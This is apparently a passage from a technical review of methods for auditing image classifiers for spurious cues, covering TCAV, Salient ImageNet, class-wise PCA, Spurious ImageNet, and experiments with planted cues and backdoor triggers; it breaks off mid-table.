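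To measure how often layers give conflicting results, Nicolson and colleagues gave each pair of class and concept a consistency score. It is 1 if every layer puts the concept on the same side of a random baseline and 0 if the layers split evenly. The average was 0.841 on Elements and 0.868 for a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. But 23% of the scores on Elements and 14% on ImageNet were 0.5 or lower, so in those cases at least a quarter of the layers put the concept on the opposite side of the baseline from the rest. Nicolson and colleagues suspect that different layers represent different aspects of a concept and recommend testing several layers.

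E-TCAV uses the penultimate layer in place of the last few layers before it, which made the test between 13% and 32% faster. Aslam and colleagues measured agreement between two layers as 1 minus the average difference between their TCAV scores. With the difference-of-averages CAV, agreement with the penultimate layer exceeded 0.75 in 45 of 60 comparisons on image networks, but some of the exceptions were far lower. On ImageNet, agreement for a ResNet-50 fell from 1.000 in the nearest layer to 0.662 in the next and 0.244 in the fifth. For a DenseNet trained on celebrity photographs, it was only 0.200 in the nearest layer.

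E-TCAV reduces the disagreement among late layers in many networks but doesn't eliminate it, and two layers that agree can both be wrong. An auditor who gets opposite results from different layers should treat the test as inconclusive.

### Cues that come with other cues

Two concepts are entangled if the CAV for one also responds to the other. Nicolson and colleagues made two versions of Elements to produce this deliberately. In the first, every combination of colour, shape and texture was equally likely. In the second, only triangles could be red, though they could also be other colours. For the class "striped triangles", the network trained on the first version had high TCAV scores only for stripes and triangles. The network trained on the second also had a high score for red, although the class doesn't depend on colour.

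Red could have been a real shortcut, but the second network recognised all 2,374 test pictures that contained striped triangles. Nicolson and colleagues conclude that it probably didn't use red, and that the score was high because the red CAV had come to resemble the triangle CAV. (Perfect recognition doesn't rule out that red added a little to the class score.)

Entanglement is a serious problem for an audit because a spurious cue is by definition correlated with the class. If most of the feeder pictures also show hummingbirds, the CAV will partly encode hummingbirds, and the class "hummingbird" will almost certainly get a high score.

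Aslam and colleagues' validation may have this flaw. They trained networks to tell blond hair from other hair in a collection where 99.35% of blond people wear no necktie, and expected the networks to treat neckties as evidence against blond hair. With the difference-of-averages CAV, the necktie score for "not blond" was 1.0 in all 15 layers tested. But few people in the necktie pictures could have been blond, so the CAV may partly encode dark hair. If so, a network that ignores neckties could get the same score.

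Neither α-TCAV nor E-TCAV fixes entanglement. Schnoor and colleagues note that smoothing cannot remove confounding from the direction. In their bird experiments, they built a more balanced CAV by comparing birds with and without an attribute within each species, then averaging over species. Its results could differ considerably from the ordinary CAV's. An auditor can do something similar by pairing photos of empty feeders with photos of the same gardens without feeders.

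Comparing CAVs also helps reveal the problem. The cosine similarity of two CAVs is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. If the feeder CAV is very similar to a hummingbird CAV, the auditor should choose new examples before trusting the score.

### Location, and a test on skin photographs

In a convolutional layer, a CAV has a separate weight for each channel at each position, so it can represent "stripes on the left" instead of stripes in general. Nicolson and colleagues trained a network on the Elements dataset with a class of striped triangles on the left. CAVs for stripes and triangles on the left had high scores for this class, but the scores of CAVs for stripes and triangles on the right often did not differ significantly from the random baseline. If an auditor's examples all show a hospital tag in the top corner, the test may therefore miss a network's response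 to tags elsewhere. The size of the CAV's weights at each position shows whether the CAV depends on where the tag appears.

Nicolson and colleagues met several of these difficulties when they trained a ResNet-50 to recognise melanoma and tested 12 clinical concepts and three possible spurious cues: rulers, dark corners and dark borders. With random counterexamples, the linear classifiers for the clinical concepts reached only 50–65% accuracy, so some did no better than guessing. Using pictures without the concept as counterexamples raised this to 60–75%, but the CAVs for opposite concepts, such as regular and irregular blood vessels, were then often the most similar to each other. They concluded that neither set of clinical CAVs could give meaningful scores.

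The classifiers for the spurious cues were more accurate, at 80–90%. The CAV for dark borders had its largest weights at the top of the picture, so the researchers randomly flipped the example pictures and refitted the CAV. This raised the accuracy, but the weights remained lopsided. The final scores gave weak evidence that the network was sensitive to dark corners. For rulers, the results suggested a positive influence on the melanoma score at one layer and a negative influence at another, and the CAVs at both layers were about equally accurate. The researchers still couldn't say whether rulers affected the diagnosis.

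### The auditor has to suspect the cue first

Like network dissection, TCAV can only find cues that somebody has thought to include, and better statistics don't change that. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that an interpretation of this kind will unavoidably leave out some human concepts. In the caption experiment, they knew to test captions because they had put them there. (A later section describes a user study that tested TCAV on cues its participants didn't know about.)

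TCAV is therefore more useful for testing a suspected cue than for finding one. The suspicion might come from the labels that network dissection gives to units, from heatmaps of misclassified pictures, or from looking through the pictures that most strongly activate each unit.

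## Human annotation of learned features across ImageNet

An auditor with no particular cue in mind can take the learned features that matter most to a class, look at the images that activate them, and decide whether each feature belongs to the class. This requires no list of concepts, but a person has to judge every feature. Researchers at the University of Maryland and the University of Tübingen have each done this for all 1,000 ImageNet classes. The two groups' lists of spurious features differ considerably, which gives some idea of how much such a search can miss.

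### Salient ImageNet

Singla and Feizi studied the penultimate layer of a robust ResNet-50. For each class, they averaged each unit's activation over the training images that the network assigned to that class, multiplied the average by the unit's weight for the class, and kept the five units with the highest results. An earlier method looked for units whose activity was associated with the network's errors. It fails when a spurious cue helps the network classify every image correctly, because there are no errors to explain.

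To limit the cost, Singla and Feizi chose the 232 classes on which two networks had been most or least accurate, which gave 1,160 pairs of class and unit. For each pair, workers on the online marketplace Mechanical Turk saw the name and definition of the class and three example photographs. They also saw the five pictures that activated the unit most strongly, each with a heatmap and a version amplified by a feature attack. They then decided whether the highlighted region was part of the main object, a separate object or the background. Five workers judged each pair, and Singla and Feizi counted the unit as spurious for that class if most chose a separate object or the background.

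By this standard, 160 of the 1,160 features were spurious, and 93 of the 232 classes had at least one. For "space bar", "miniskirt" and "seatbelt", all five features were spurious. Spurious features were more common at the fourth and fifth ranks than at higher ranks, so Singla and Feizi suggest that a thorough search should go beyond five features per class.

Workers earned $0.10 per task, or about $8 an hour, which implies about 45 seconds per judgement. The 5,800 judgements therefore took roughly 73 hours and cost $580 in wages. Workers also had to give reasons for their judgements. The instructions told them to use the amplified pictures only when a heatmap covered several things, and their reasons include "highlighted", which referred to the heatmaps, more than 1,200 times and "amplified" only 29 times. The labels therefore depend mostly on heatmaps, and some are probably affected by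 the ambiguity described in the first section.

Five pictures are a small sample, so Singla and Feizi checked whether each label held for more of the class. For each spurious feature, they took the 65 pictures with the highest activation, out of about 1,300 ImageNet training pictures in the class, and showed workers the top five and bottom five of those 65. For 152 of the 160 features (95%), most workers agreed that the heatmaps marked the same thing in both groups. A label based on five pictures can therefore usually be applied to all 65. The resulting dataset, Salient ImageNet, has 52,521 pictures with masks that mark core and spurious regions.

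### Adding noise to core and spurious regions

The masks make it possible to test any ImageNet classifier, not just the one that supplied the features. Singla and Feizi added random noise to the marked region and measured how much accuracy fell:

altered picture = x + σ · (z × m)

Here z is random noise, m is the mask (with values from 0 to 1), and σ sets the strength of the noise. They preferred adding noise to blacking out the region because networks have rarely seen black patches in training and may fail for that reason alone. At σ = 0.25, a person can still easily recognise what the picture shows.

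An ordinary ResNet-50 recognised 95.4% of the pictures in the class "drake". Adding noise to any spurious region, such as the water, lowered its accuracy by at least 41.5%, while adding noise to any core region, such as the bird's head, lowered it by at most 4.6%. In 34 of the 93 classes with a spurious feature, noise on some spurious region lowered accuracy by at least 20% more than noise on some core region did.

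Singla and Feizi also compared the average drops for four standard networks: ResNet-50, Wide ResNet-50-2, EfficientNet-B4 and EfficientNet-B7. The drops were about the same for core and spurious regions, for every network and at every noise level. Noise on the core regions should have caused far larger drops if the networks had relied mainly on the objects. The drops varied greatly between classes, however. The ResNet-50 recognised every clean picture of both triumphal arches and ostriches. With heavy noise (σ = 2) on the spurious regions, it still recognised about 40% of the arches but almost none of the ostriches.

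The test measures how much a network depends on a region when the object is also in the picture. It can't show whether the water alone would make the network predict "drake", and Neuhaus and colleagues object that it therefore leaves open whether any of these features is harmful. The masks are also approximate, so noise meant for the water can spill onto the bird, and part of the drop may come from damage to the object.

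### From 232 classes to all 1,000

Singla, Moayeri and Feizi (2022), in *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet*, applied the same procedure to the remaining 768 classes. Across all 1,000 classes, they report that 630 of 5,000 features were spurious, though the two batches, of 160 and 468, add up to 628. The spurious features were in 357 classes, and in 15 of these all five features were spurious. The share of spurious features was 14% in the first batch and 12% in the second, so the unusual choice of the first 232 classes seems to have made little difference. At the earlier pace and rate of pay, judging all 5,000 features would take about 310 hours and cost $2,500.

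They also repeated the label check on larger sets, each made up of the 260 pictures (a fifth of the class) that activated a feature most strongly. Workers looked at 15 pictures from each set and confirmed 96.5% of the core features but only 86.8% of the spurious ones. A likely reason is that nearly every picture of a bee shows the bee's body, while a cue such as a flower may appear in fewer than 260 pictures, so the rest of the set shows something else that activates the feature. An auditor who uses a feature to collect pictures of a cue should therefore check the pictures with the weakest activations in the set as well as those with the strongest.

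Some units, like the watermark channel in the first section, were spurious for one class and core for another. One unit, which probably detects mountains, was spurious for the classes alpine ibex, marmot and ski but core for mountain, valley and volcano.

### Sorting a class by its cues

Wang, Moayeri and colleagues (2022), in *Spuriosity Rankings*, used the 630 labels to sort the pictures within each class. A picture's spuriosity is its average activation on the units marked spurious for its class, after rescaling each unit to that class:

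spuriosity(x) = average over spurious units j of (φ_j(x) − μ_j) / s_j

Here μ_j and s_j are the mean and standard deviation of the unit's activation over the class. For "otter", the pictures at the top of the ranking show otters in water, and the pictures at the bottom show otters on land. A class's spurious gap is the difference in accuracy between its ten highest-ranked and ten lowest-ranked test pictures. Unlike the noise test, this measure uses only unaltered photographs.

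All 89 models that Wang and colleagues tested were 10 to 30% less accurate when the cues were absent. Some of that drop may have other causes, since an otter on land may also be in an unusual pose or further from the camera.

In 15.7% of the classes, accuracy was lower on the pictures with the strongest spurious cues than on those with the weakest. For "car wheel", it was 54.2% lower. The main spurious cue for this class is the body of a car, which is a core feature of several other classes, so the model is likely to label a picture that shows a lot of car as a type of car. The labels often contribute to the drop in accuracy. In the five classes with the largest drops, 80% of the pictures with the strongest cues contained objects from several classes, compared with 8% of those with the weakest. Overall, 63.8% of the spurious features were core features of some other class.

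The two ways of measuring reliance can disagree. Using the noise test, Singla and colleagues found that CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions, was highly susceptible to spurious features when used without further training on ImageNet. Wang and colleagues found that CLIP did better on pictures without the cues than its accuracy on pictures with them would predict. The introduction to their paper calls CLIP the most biased model, but the results section supports the finding given here. Noise may hurt CLIP for reasons unrelated to cues, so the result on natural photographs is probably the better guide to how CLIP handles a picture without the usual cue, such as an otter on land.

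Wang and colleagues also reduced the computation needed to search other datasets. They kept the robust ImageNet network's features and trained only a new last layer, which takes minutes. On a collection of faces, this revealed that a gender classifier relied on suits and ties to predict "male" and on the colour pink to predict "female".

### Directions that vary within a class

A ranking by average contribution tends to miss occasional cues. It can also miss a cue spread over several units if those units also respond to the object. Neuhaus and colleagues addressed both problems with class-wise neural principal component analysis (PCA). Ordinary PCA finds the direction along which a set of data points varies most, then the perpendicular direction that accounts for most of the remaining variation, and so on. Here the data points are the pictures of one class, and the axes are the units' contributions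 to that class's score.

Suppose only two units contribute to the "hummingbird" score, the bias is zero, and one of four training pictures shows a feeder.

| Picture | Unit A | Unit B | Class score | Position along (0.6, 0.8) | Contribution α |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each of three without a feeder | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 | −0.5 | −0.7 |
| One with a feeder | 2.2 | 2.6 | 4.8 | 1.5 | 2.1 |
| Average of the four | 1.3 | 1.4 | 2.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

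Both units are active in every picture, so neither would look like a feeder detector. But all the variation lies along the direction (0.6, 0.8), and a picture's position along it depends only on whether there is a feeder. Multiplying that position by the sum of the direction's entries, 1.4, gives its contribution to the score. The feeder picture's contribution is 2.1, and adding the average score of 2.7 gives its actual score of 4.8.

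The general derivation follows the same steps. Let ψ(x) be the list of contributions w_kj φ_j(x) for class k, and ψ̄ its average over the training pictures of that class. PCA gives directions v_1, v_2 and so on, and the contribution of direction l is

α_l(x) = (sum of the entries of v_l) × (v_l · (ψ(x) − ψ̄))

Since the directions together span the whole space, the class score is exactly

f_k(x) = α_1(x) + α_2(x) + … + α_D(x) + constant

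The constant is the average score of the class. An auditor can therefore read off how much each direction, or component, adds to the score of any picture. (SpuFix, a removal method covered later, relies on this.)

The method would miss a cue that appeared with equal strength in every picture of a class, because the cue would add nothing to the variation. Only a ranking by averages could find it.

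### Starting from a grey image

To see what a component responds to, Neuhaus and colleagues start with a uniformly grey image and change it in 200 small steps to raise α_l as far as possible, within a fixed limit on the total change. The network is again a robust ResNet-50. Singla and Feizi's feature attack starts from a photograph that already activates the unit strongly, so it mostly enhances what is in the photograph. Anything that appears in the grey image must come from what the network has learned. For one hummingbird component, the result was a feeder without a bird.

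They then checked how confidently the network assigned each generated image to the class. The procedure raises only one component, not the confidence, so high confidence is a strong sign that the cue can trigger the class without the object. For each class, they generated images for the 128 components with the most variation and kept the ten whose images got the highest confidence.

A machine learning researcher then looked at the generated image for each component, the five training pictures with the highest α_l, and heatmaps of all six. A component counted as spurious only if it met three conditions:

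- The generated image mainly showed something that doesn't belong to the class.
- The five training pictures consistently showed the same thing.
- The heatmaps were mostly off the class object.

This took about 45 seconds per class, or 13 hours for all 1,000 classes. The researcher marked 337 components as spurious. A second person checked these, and the pair kept the 322 that both considered spurious, which covered 233 classes. The 13 hours are far fewer than the roughly 310 estimated above for paid workers, but they allow less than five seconds per component. The second person checked only the marked components, so any spurious ones that the researcher missed stayed off the list.

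### Why the two lists disagree

The difference between 630 features and 322 is partly deliberate. Singla and Feizi looked for any spurious feature and decided by majority vote, mainly from heatmaps. Neuhaus and colleagues looked only for harmful ones and required the cue to appear in an image generated from a plain grey one. Given these differences, it isn't surprising that at least 124 classes have a spurious feature on the longer list and none on the shorter one.

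The stricter criteria can't explain the cues that appear only on the shorter list. Neuhaus and colleagues later built a test set from 100 of their features, each from a different class, and Singla and Feizi had reported no spurious feature for 46 of those classes. "Hummingbird" is one of the 46. Singla and Feizi's top five units for this class responded to very similar pictures, and none responded specifically to the feeder. To check whether the choice of network was responsible, Neuhaus and colleagues ran their PCA on Singla and Feizi's own robust ResNet-50. The feeder appeared among the top five components, so the network had learned the cue even though the ranking of single units missed it.

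The same thing happened in other classes. For "badger", three of the top five units had the same five strongest pictures, so workers judged nearly the same evidence three times. For "groom", four units responded to similar pictures, and workers called three of the units spurious and one core, mostly by votes of three to two. PCA on the same network separated the bride, the ceiling lights and the trees into different components, because its directions must be at right angles to each other. But for "lumbermill", the top five PCA components still included two overlapping pairs.

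Neither list is complete. An auditor with time for both should rank units by average contribution and components by variation, since each ranking can reveal cues that the other misses.

### Photographs of the cue alone

The 100-feature test set is called Spurious ImageNet. For each feature, Neuhaus and colleagues sorted the 9 million photographs in OpenImages, a public collection, by α_l and kept 75 that two people judged to contain the cue but not the class object. Examples include a feeder without a hummingbird for the class "hummingbird" and graffiti without a train for "freight car".

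The score for a class is the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen ImageNet test picture of the class gets a higher probability for that class than a randomly chosen picture of the cue alone. Suppose two hummingbird pictures get probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6, and two empty feeders get 0.7 and 0.2. The hummingbird picture has the higher probability in three of the four pairings, so the AUC is 0.75. Perfect separation gives 1, and guessing gives 0.5. The table below shows the average AUC over the 100 classes for some of the models, before any correction.

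| Model | Training data | ImageNet accuracy | Average AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 57.4% | 0.630 |
| ResNet-101 | ImageNet | 82.8% | 0.748 |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet | 84.8% | 0.803 |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 81.2% | 0.851 |
| VOLO-D5 | ImageNet | 87.1% | 0.882 |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet-21k, then ImageNet | 87.0% | 0.910 |
| ViT-L CLIP | 2 billion captioned pictures, then ImageNet | 88.2% | 0.912 |
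| EfficientNet-B5, Noisy Student | 300 million further pictures and ImageNet | 86.1% | 0.924 |
| BEiTV2-L | ImageNet-21k | not reported | 0.951 |

ImageNet-21k is a larger version of ImageNet with about 21,000 classes. Some of these, including bird feeders, flags and eucalyptus, are cues for the usual 1,000 classes. A network that has learned "bird feeder" as a class can assign an empty feeder to it rather than to one of the usual 1,000, which may be why models trained on ImageNet-21k score higher. Part of the gain disappears when the model goes back to 1,000 classes, with BEiTV2-L falling from 0.951 to 0.921. All the models that Neuhaus and colleagues scored date from early 2023 or before, so the table is weak evidence about the classifiers in use today.

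The selection of pictures affects the scores. The set includes a picture only if at least two of four chosen classifiers (the robust ResNet-50, a ResNeXt-101, an EfficientNet-B5 and a ConvNeXt-B) wrongly predicted the class. Average scores are therefore probably lower than they would be on a random sample of empty feeders, and they don't measure how often feeders fool a classifier in everyday use. The selection also puts those four classifiers at a disadvantage. Another model's mistakes are in the set only if at least two of the four made them too, so a model with unusual weaknesses may look better than it is.

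The failures also occur on pictures chosen without consulting any model. Neuhaus and colleagues collected ten such pictures each of feeders, houses by canals and US flags. The robust ResNet-50 classified six of the feeders as "hummingbird", eight of the canal scenes as "gondola" and seven of the flags as "flagpole". It got 21 of the 30 pictures wrong, although it is the weakest model in the table.

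A high AUC can also hide a serious fault, because it compares probabilities without measuring which class gets the highest one. The cue for "quill" is handwriting. The ConvNeXt-L pre-trained on ImageNet-21k has an AUC of 0.93 for this class, yet it labelled more than 70% of the handwriting pictures "quill" (the paper gives both 71% and 76%). It was only slightly less confident about them than about real quills. For "puck", the same model had an AUC of 0.69 and labelled every picture of the cue "puck". Neuhaus and colleagues conclude that the puck in the training pictures is too small or not visible at all, and that the network has learned to recognise ice hockey instead. Audits should therefore report the share of cue-only pictures that a classifier gets wrong for each class, alongside the average AUC.

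### Whether the labels hold for other models

Both lists come from robust networks, which few people would deploy. The robust ResNet-50 in the table is much less accurate than the ordinary models and relies more on the cues. If other networks had learned different cues, the lists would not help much in auditing them.

Wang and colleagues provide the broadest evidence that they are useful. They calculated each model's spurious gap in each of the 357 classes and found an average correlation of 0.69 between models, so a class with a large gap in one model usually had a large gap in the others. The gaps also varied about three times as much between classes as between models. Wang and colleagues argue that the training data affect which cues a model learns far more than the training method does, and the ImageNet-21k results are consistent with this.

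*Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (Kang, Anzaku and colleagues, 2025) looks for spurious correlations without using human-labelled features. A vision transformer splits a picture into patches, called tokens, and can process the picture with some of them missing. Kang and colleagues removed each of the 196 tokens in turn and measured how much the probability of the correct class fell. They divided the largest drop outside the human-drawn box around the object by the largest drop inside it. A ratio above 1 means the most influential patch lies outside the box.

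They compared three networks with the same architecture but different training. One learned from labels, while the other two, DINO and MAE, first learned from pictures without labels. On pictures that all three classified correctly, the average ratio was 0.64 for the first network, 0.35 for DINO and 0.68 for MAE, so the training method considerably affected how much a network relied on the surroundings. Yet "space bar", "puck" and "ping-pong ball" were the three classes with the highest ratios in all three networks. In Singla and Feizi's study, which used a different architecture and method, "space bar" was also one of the classes for which workers marked all five features as spurious.

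The two results are compatible. The data largely determine which classes have a problem, and training affects how serious it is. But all three objects are tiny, which makes the agreement less striking. A small box contains few patches, so the most influential patch is likely to lie outside it whatever the network has learned. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that their boxes are only a stand-in for core features and that they haven't checked the ratios against known spurious cues.

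They also compared their token ratio with a noise test on 4,375 pictures from 20 classes of Salient ImageNet. The two methods counted as agreeing on a picture if both put more weight on the object or both put more on its surroundings. They agreed on 59.5% to 79.5% of the pictures, depending on the network and on whether the ratio used averages or maxima. This agreement is modest, because if each method independently favoured the object in 80% of pictures, they would agree on 68% by chance.

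An auditor can therefore use the published lists to decide which cues to test in another model trained on ImageNet, but still has to measure how much that model relies on each one. A cue that only the new model has learned won't be on either list. For a model trained on other data, the auditor would have to repeat the search on that data, perhaps using Wang and colleagues' shortcut of training only a new last layer.

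## Experiments with planted cues the auditor does not know about

Each of the two ImageNet lists contains cues that the other lacks, but comparing them can't show how many cues are absent from both. To count missed cues, an experimenter has to know which cues a network relies on, and the surest way is to plant one. The experimenter adds a cue to the training pictures of one class, confirms that the trained network relies on it, and gives the network to an auditor without mentioning the cue.

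Including some networks without a planted cue lets researchers count false alarms too. Suppose an auditor examines 20 networks with a planted cue and 20 without, and reports a problem in 12 of the first group and 5 of the second. The hit rate is 60% and the false alarm rate is 25%. Nobody can calculate either rate for ordinary networks, because nobody already knows which ones rely on spurious features.

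### A hospital tag, a stripe and a blur

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, imagine an engineer who receives a network that grades knee arthritis and doesn't know that it relies partly on a hospital tag on the X-ray. They recreated this situation with hand X-rays in five age groups, knee X-rays in five grades of arthritis, and photographs of ten dog breeds. They added a hospital tag reading "MGH", a pair of vertical stripes, or a background blur to the training pictures of one class.

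Adebayo and colleagues then checked that each network had learned the cue by measuring its spurious score. This is the share of pictures the network had put in other classes that switch to the cue's class when the cue is added. For example, if the network had put 200 X-rays in other classes and labels 180 of them "pre-puberty" once the tag is pasted on, the score is 0.9. They called a network spurious if it scored above 0.85 for a cue, and normal if it scored below 0.1 for all three cues and every class.

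With both kinds of network available, they could measure three things about an explanation method:

- **Known cue:** whether the explanation of a spurious network points to the cue when the picture contains it.
- **Unknown cue:** how similar the explanations of spurious and normal networks are on pictures without the cue. If they look alike, the auditor gets no warning.
- **False alarm:** how similar the explanations of the two networks are on pictures with the cue. If they look alike, the auditor may accuse a normal network.

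For heatmaps, they used a visual similarity index that equals 1 for identical images. They read 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high. The table gives the range of scores across four heatmap methods and three sets of pictures.

| Heatmaps compared | Tag | Blur |
|---|---|---|
| Known cue: spurious network against an ideal map that marks only the cue | 0.47–0.88 | 0.13–0.35 |
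| Unknown cue: spurious against normal network, cue absent | 0.32–0.75 | 0.22–0.71 |
| False alarm: spurious against normal network, cue present | 0.45–0.73 | 0.33–0.73 |

When the tag was in the picture, the heatmaps usually marked it. But they also marked it for normal networks, whose maps had a similarity of 0.41 to 0.81 to the ideal map. For dog breeds, the plain gradient method matched the ideal map better on the normal network (0.76) than on the spurious one (0.71), so an auditor with only that heatmap would have had more reason to suspect the normal network.

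For blur, the heatmaps mostly failed even when the cue was present. (An appendix table gives 0.49 to 0.92 for what looks like the same measure on hand X-rays, so the size of this failure is uncertain.)

The evidence on unknown cues is weaker than the paper's conclusion suggests. For three of the four methods, the similarity between heatmaps from spurious and normal networks in the tag experiment was only 0.32 to 0.42, so the heatmaps differed. But heatmaps from two normal networks also differ, and an auditor who sees an unusual heatmap of a wrist has no obvious reason to suspect a hospital tag.

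### Concept tests on the same networks

The TCAV results are clearer. For the hand X-rays, the ordinary concepts were six regions that a radiologist inspects, such as the wrist and the finger joints. Adebayo and colleagues tested whether the TCAV scores of spurious and normal networks could come from the same distribution. When they included the tag or the stripe as a concept, the test detected the network's reliance on it, but it missed the blur even when they included blur as a concept. When they used only the ordinary concepts, they found no significant difference for any of the three cues. TCAV tests each concept separately, so a network can respond to wrists in the usual way and still depend on a tag.

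Adebayo and colleagues also conclude that TCAV is less prone to false alarms than heatmaps, but their test doesn't seem to support this. They found no significant difference between normal and spurious networks on the false alarm measure, and by their definition such similarity makes false alarms more likely.

ACE avoids the need to name a cue by generating concepts automatically. It cuts pictures into segments, groups similar segments, and runs TCAV on each group. Adebayo and colleagues tested only the cutting step, which isolated the tag in 25% of pictures and didn't work for the stripe or the blur. The isolated tags might still form a group of their own, so this result is stronger evidence against ACE for the stripe and the blur than for the tag.

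In the unknown-cue condition, the auditor doesn't know about the cue and has no pictures that contain it. This is harsher than many real audits, where the auditor can look at the training data. Someone who sorted the pre-puberty X-rays by the activation of an important unit, as in the ImageNet annotation studies, would probably see a tag on every one. Adebayo and colleagues didn't test that kind of inspection, so their negative result may not extend to it.

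### Ratings from 200 participants

To test whether people could use these explanations, Adebayo and colleagues asked 200 participants how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed network for deployment, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). They told only a randomly chosen group about possible spurious cues. Participants saw SmoothGrad heatmaps, TCAV scores, the training pictures that most influenced a prediction, or, in the control condition, the predictions alone. The table gives the median ratings, and an asterisk marks results that the paper reports as statistically significant.

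| Explanation | Normal network, uninformed | Normal network, informed | Spurious network, uninformed | Spurious network, informed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad heatmaps | 4* | 4* | 3* | 3 |
| TCAV | 4* | 3 | 3* | 2* |
| Influential training pictures | 3* | 3 | 3* | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Only the informed participants with TCAV scores rejected the spurious network, giving it a median rating of 2. Uninformed participants got some help from heatmaps or TCAV scores, rating the spurious network one point below the normal one. But their median rating of 3 for the spurious network means they were undecided, and an undecided auditor may well approve it.

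A warning didn't help participants who lacked a useful tool. Those who were warned but saw only predictions gave the normal network a 3 and the spurious one a 4. Professional auditors might do better, since only 51 of the 200 participants described themselves as machine learning researchers or practitioners, and 52 were not familiar with the field.

### Recovering implanted triggers

Other experiments use trojans, also called backdoors, which are implanted links between a trigger and a wrong class. For example, a network with a trojan might classify any picture containing a fork as "cicada". A trojan resembles a harmful spurious feature that someone created on purpose.

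Denain and Steinhardt (2022), in *Auditing Visualizations*, call such tests counterauditing. They compared 24 deliberately altered networks with 12 normal ones that differed only in their random starting points. A method detected an altered network if the images it produced for that network were more unusual, on average, than those it produced for any normal network. The methods caught nearly all of the ten networks whose changes mostly also lowered ordinary test accuracy, but the other 14 were harder to detect. The table compares Caricatures, which generates an image of what a layer responds to in a photograph, with a heatmap method called integrated gradients.

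| Alteration | Networks | Detected by Caricatures | Detected by integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor | 6 | 6 | 1 |
| Class number written in the corner of some or all training pictures | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| One class missing from training | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Faces blurred in training | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Neither method was better overall, and an auditor who used only one would have missed most faults of one kind. Knowing that a network is unusual also doesn't reveal the cue. Denain and Steinhardt checked whether the method's images were more unusual for photographs with the written number than for photographs without it. For Caricatures, 25 of the 28 AUC values were between 0.40 and 0.60, close to guessing.

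In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) implanted 12 triggers in a ResNet-50. The triggers were small patches, natural objects such as forks, or whole-picture styles such as the texture of jellybeans. They then used nine tools to generate images of whatever triggered each class. For each tool, 100 people tried to pick the true trigger from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. On average, people chose correctly less than half the time with every tool, and none of the tools succeeded on the styles.

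The tools included images generated for the ten penultimate-layer units that contributed most to the affected class, which is close to how Singla and Feizi chose units on ImageNet. These images were less helpful than images generated for the class score. Casper and colleagues suggest that several units usually represent a trigger together and that many of the units shown are unrelated to it. The comparison with Singla and Feizi isn't exact, because they used a robust network and also showed real photographs.

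*The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) describes a later contest in which the best result exceeded the earlier best average of 49%. The organisers also included four secret natural-object triggers. Two of the five entries identified all four, two identified three, and one identified only one. Entrants still could not identify style triggers.

TextCAVs, one of the two perfect entries, is a version of TCAV that computes a concept's direction from its name instead of from example pictures. It compared the altered network with an ordinary ImageNet network and ranked a long list of words by how much more sensitive the altered network was to each. This removes much of the need to suspect a cue in advance, but it requires a clean network for comparison. An auditor of a network with natural cues rarely has one, because another network trained on the same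 pictures will probably have learned the same cues.

### Planted cues are stronger and cleaner than natural ones

Casper and colleagues say that finding trojans may be much easier than finding real faults, because implanting a trojan tends to create a strong association. Adebayo and colleagues' cues each marked a single class, and the 0.85 cut-off excluded networks that relied on them only partly, whereas a natural cue such as a feeder appears in only some of its class's pictures. A tag pasted on an X-ray also has a clear edge and is independent of the bones, while water surrounds an otter and affects how the animal looks. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) lists detecting natural trojans, and detecting trojans that often fail to work, as separate research questions.

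A recognisable object seems to be easier to find than a texture spread over the whole picture, even if the network responds to the object less reliably. One of the contest's secret triggers, a chair, produced the wrong class in only 17.6% of cases, yet four of the five entries found it. The jellybean style worked in 96% of cases, but the tools couldn't recover it.

Planted cues are also easier to judge. An auditor who sees that a network predicts "cicada" from forks will know that something is wrong, but might accept water as reasonable evidence for an otter. Hit rates on planted cues therefore probably overstate how well the tools would work on natural cues of the same visual kind. These rates are most useful for comparing tools and for finding types of cue, such as blur and style, that a tool misses even under favourable conditions.

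There seems to be no published test of this kind for sparse dictionaries in vision, which split a layer's activity into many separate features (see the next section). *BlueGlass* (2025) reports a dictionary feature in an object detector that responds strongly to hands and may be spurious. Nobody planted this cue, so the finding can't be used to estimate how many others the search missed.

Chen, Li and Peng (2026), in *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, use a related kind of dictionary to look for spurious cues in vision transformers without naming the cues first. Ablating the ten most important dictionary features for each of 50 ImageNet classes reduced a CLIP model's average accuracy from 60% to 22%, while ablating random features caused no comparable drop. This is good evidence that the model depends on the features the method selects, but the experiment does not measure how often the method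 misses spurious cues or flags features that are not spurious.

### Cues that don't show in a panel of pictures

Background blur looks like ordinary photography, but anyone who looks for it can see it. Other cues are nearly impossible to see, such as the faint traces that cameras and image software leave in the pixels. Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) show in *Invisible Shortcuts* that networks learn these traces when they correlate with the picture's content. In one large web collection, for example, photographs of football tend to have longer focal lengths than photographs of plots of land. If the five pictures that most strongly activated a unit all showed footballers, an auditor might mark the unit as core, even if it responded partly to traces of the lens.

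Stojnić and colleagues planted such a cue in ImageNet. They defined 22 settings for JPEG compression and assigned one at random to each class. They varied the share of training pictures that used their class's setting, and gave the remaining pictures random settings. As the share rose, the trained ResNet-50s encoded compression more strongly and relied on it more. When the correlation between class and setting was strong, accuracy fell on the original test pictures but rose on test pictures compressed in the same way as the training pictures. A developer who tested on a held-out part of the same data would therefore have seen an improvement.

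Ordinary networks encode these traces too. Stojnić and colleagues trained a linear classifier to predict each property from the features of a ResNet-50 trained on unaltered ImageNet images.

| Property | Possible answers | Random guessing | Accuracy of the linear classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | 6 | 17% | 37.3% |
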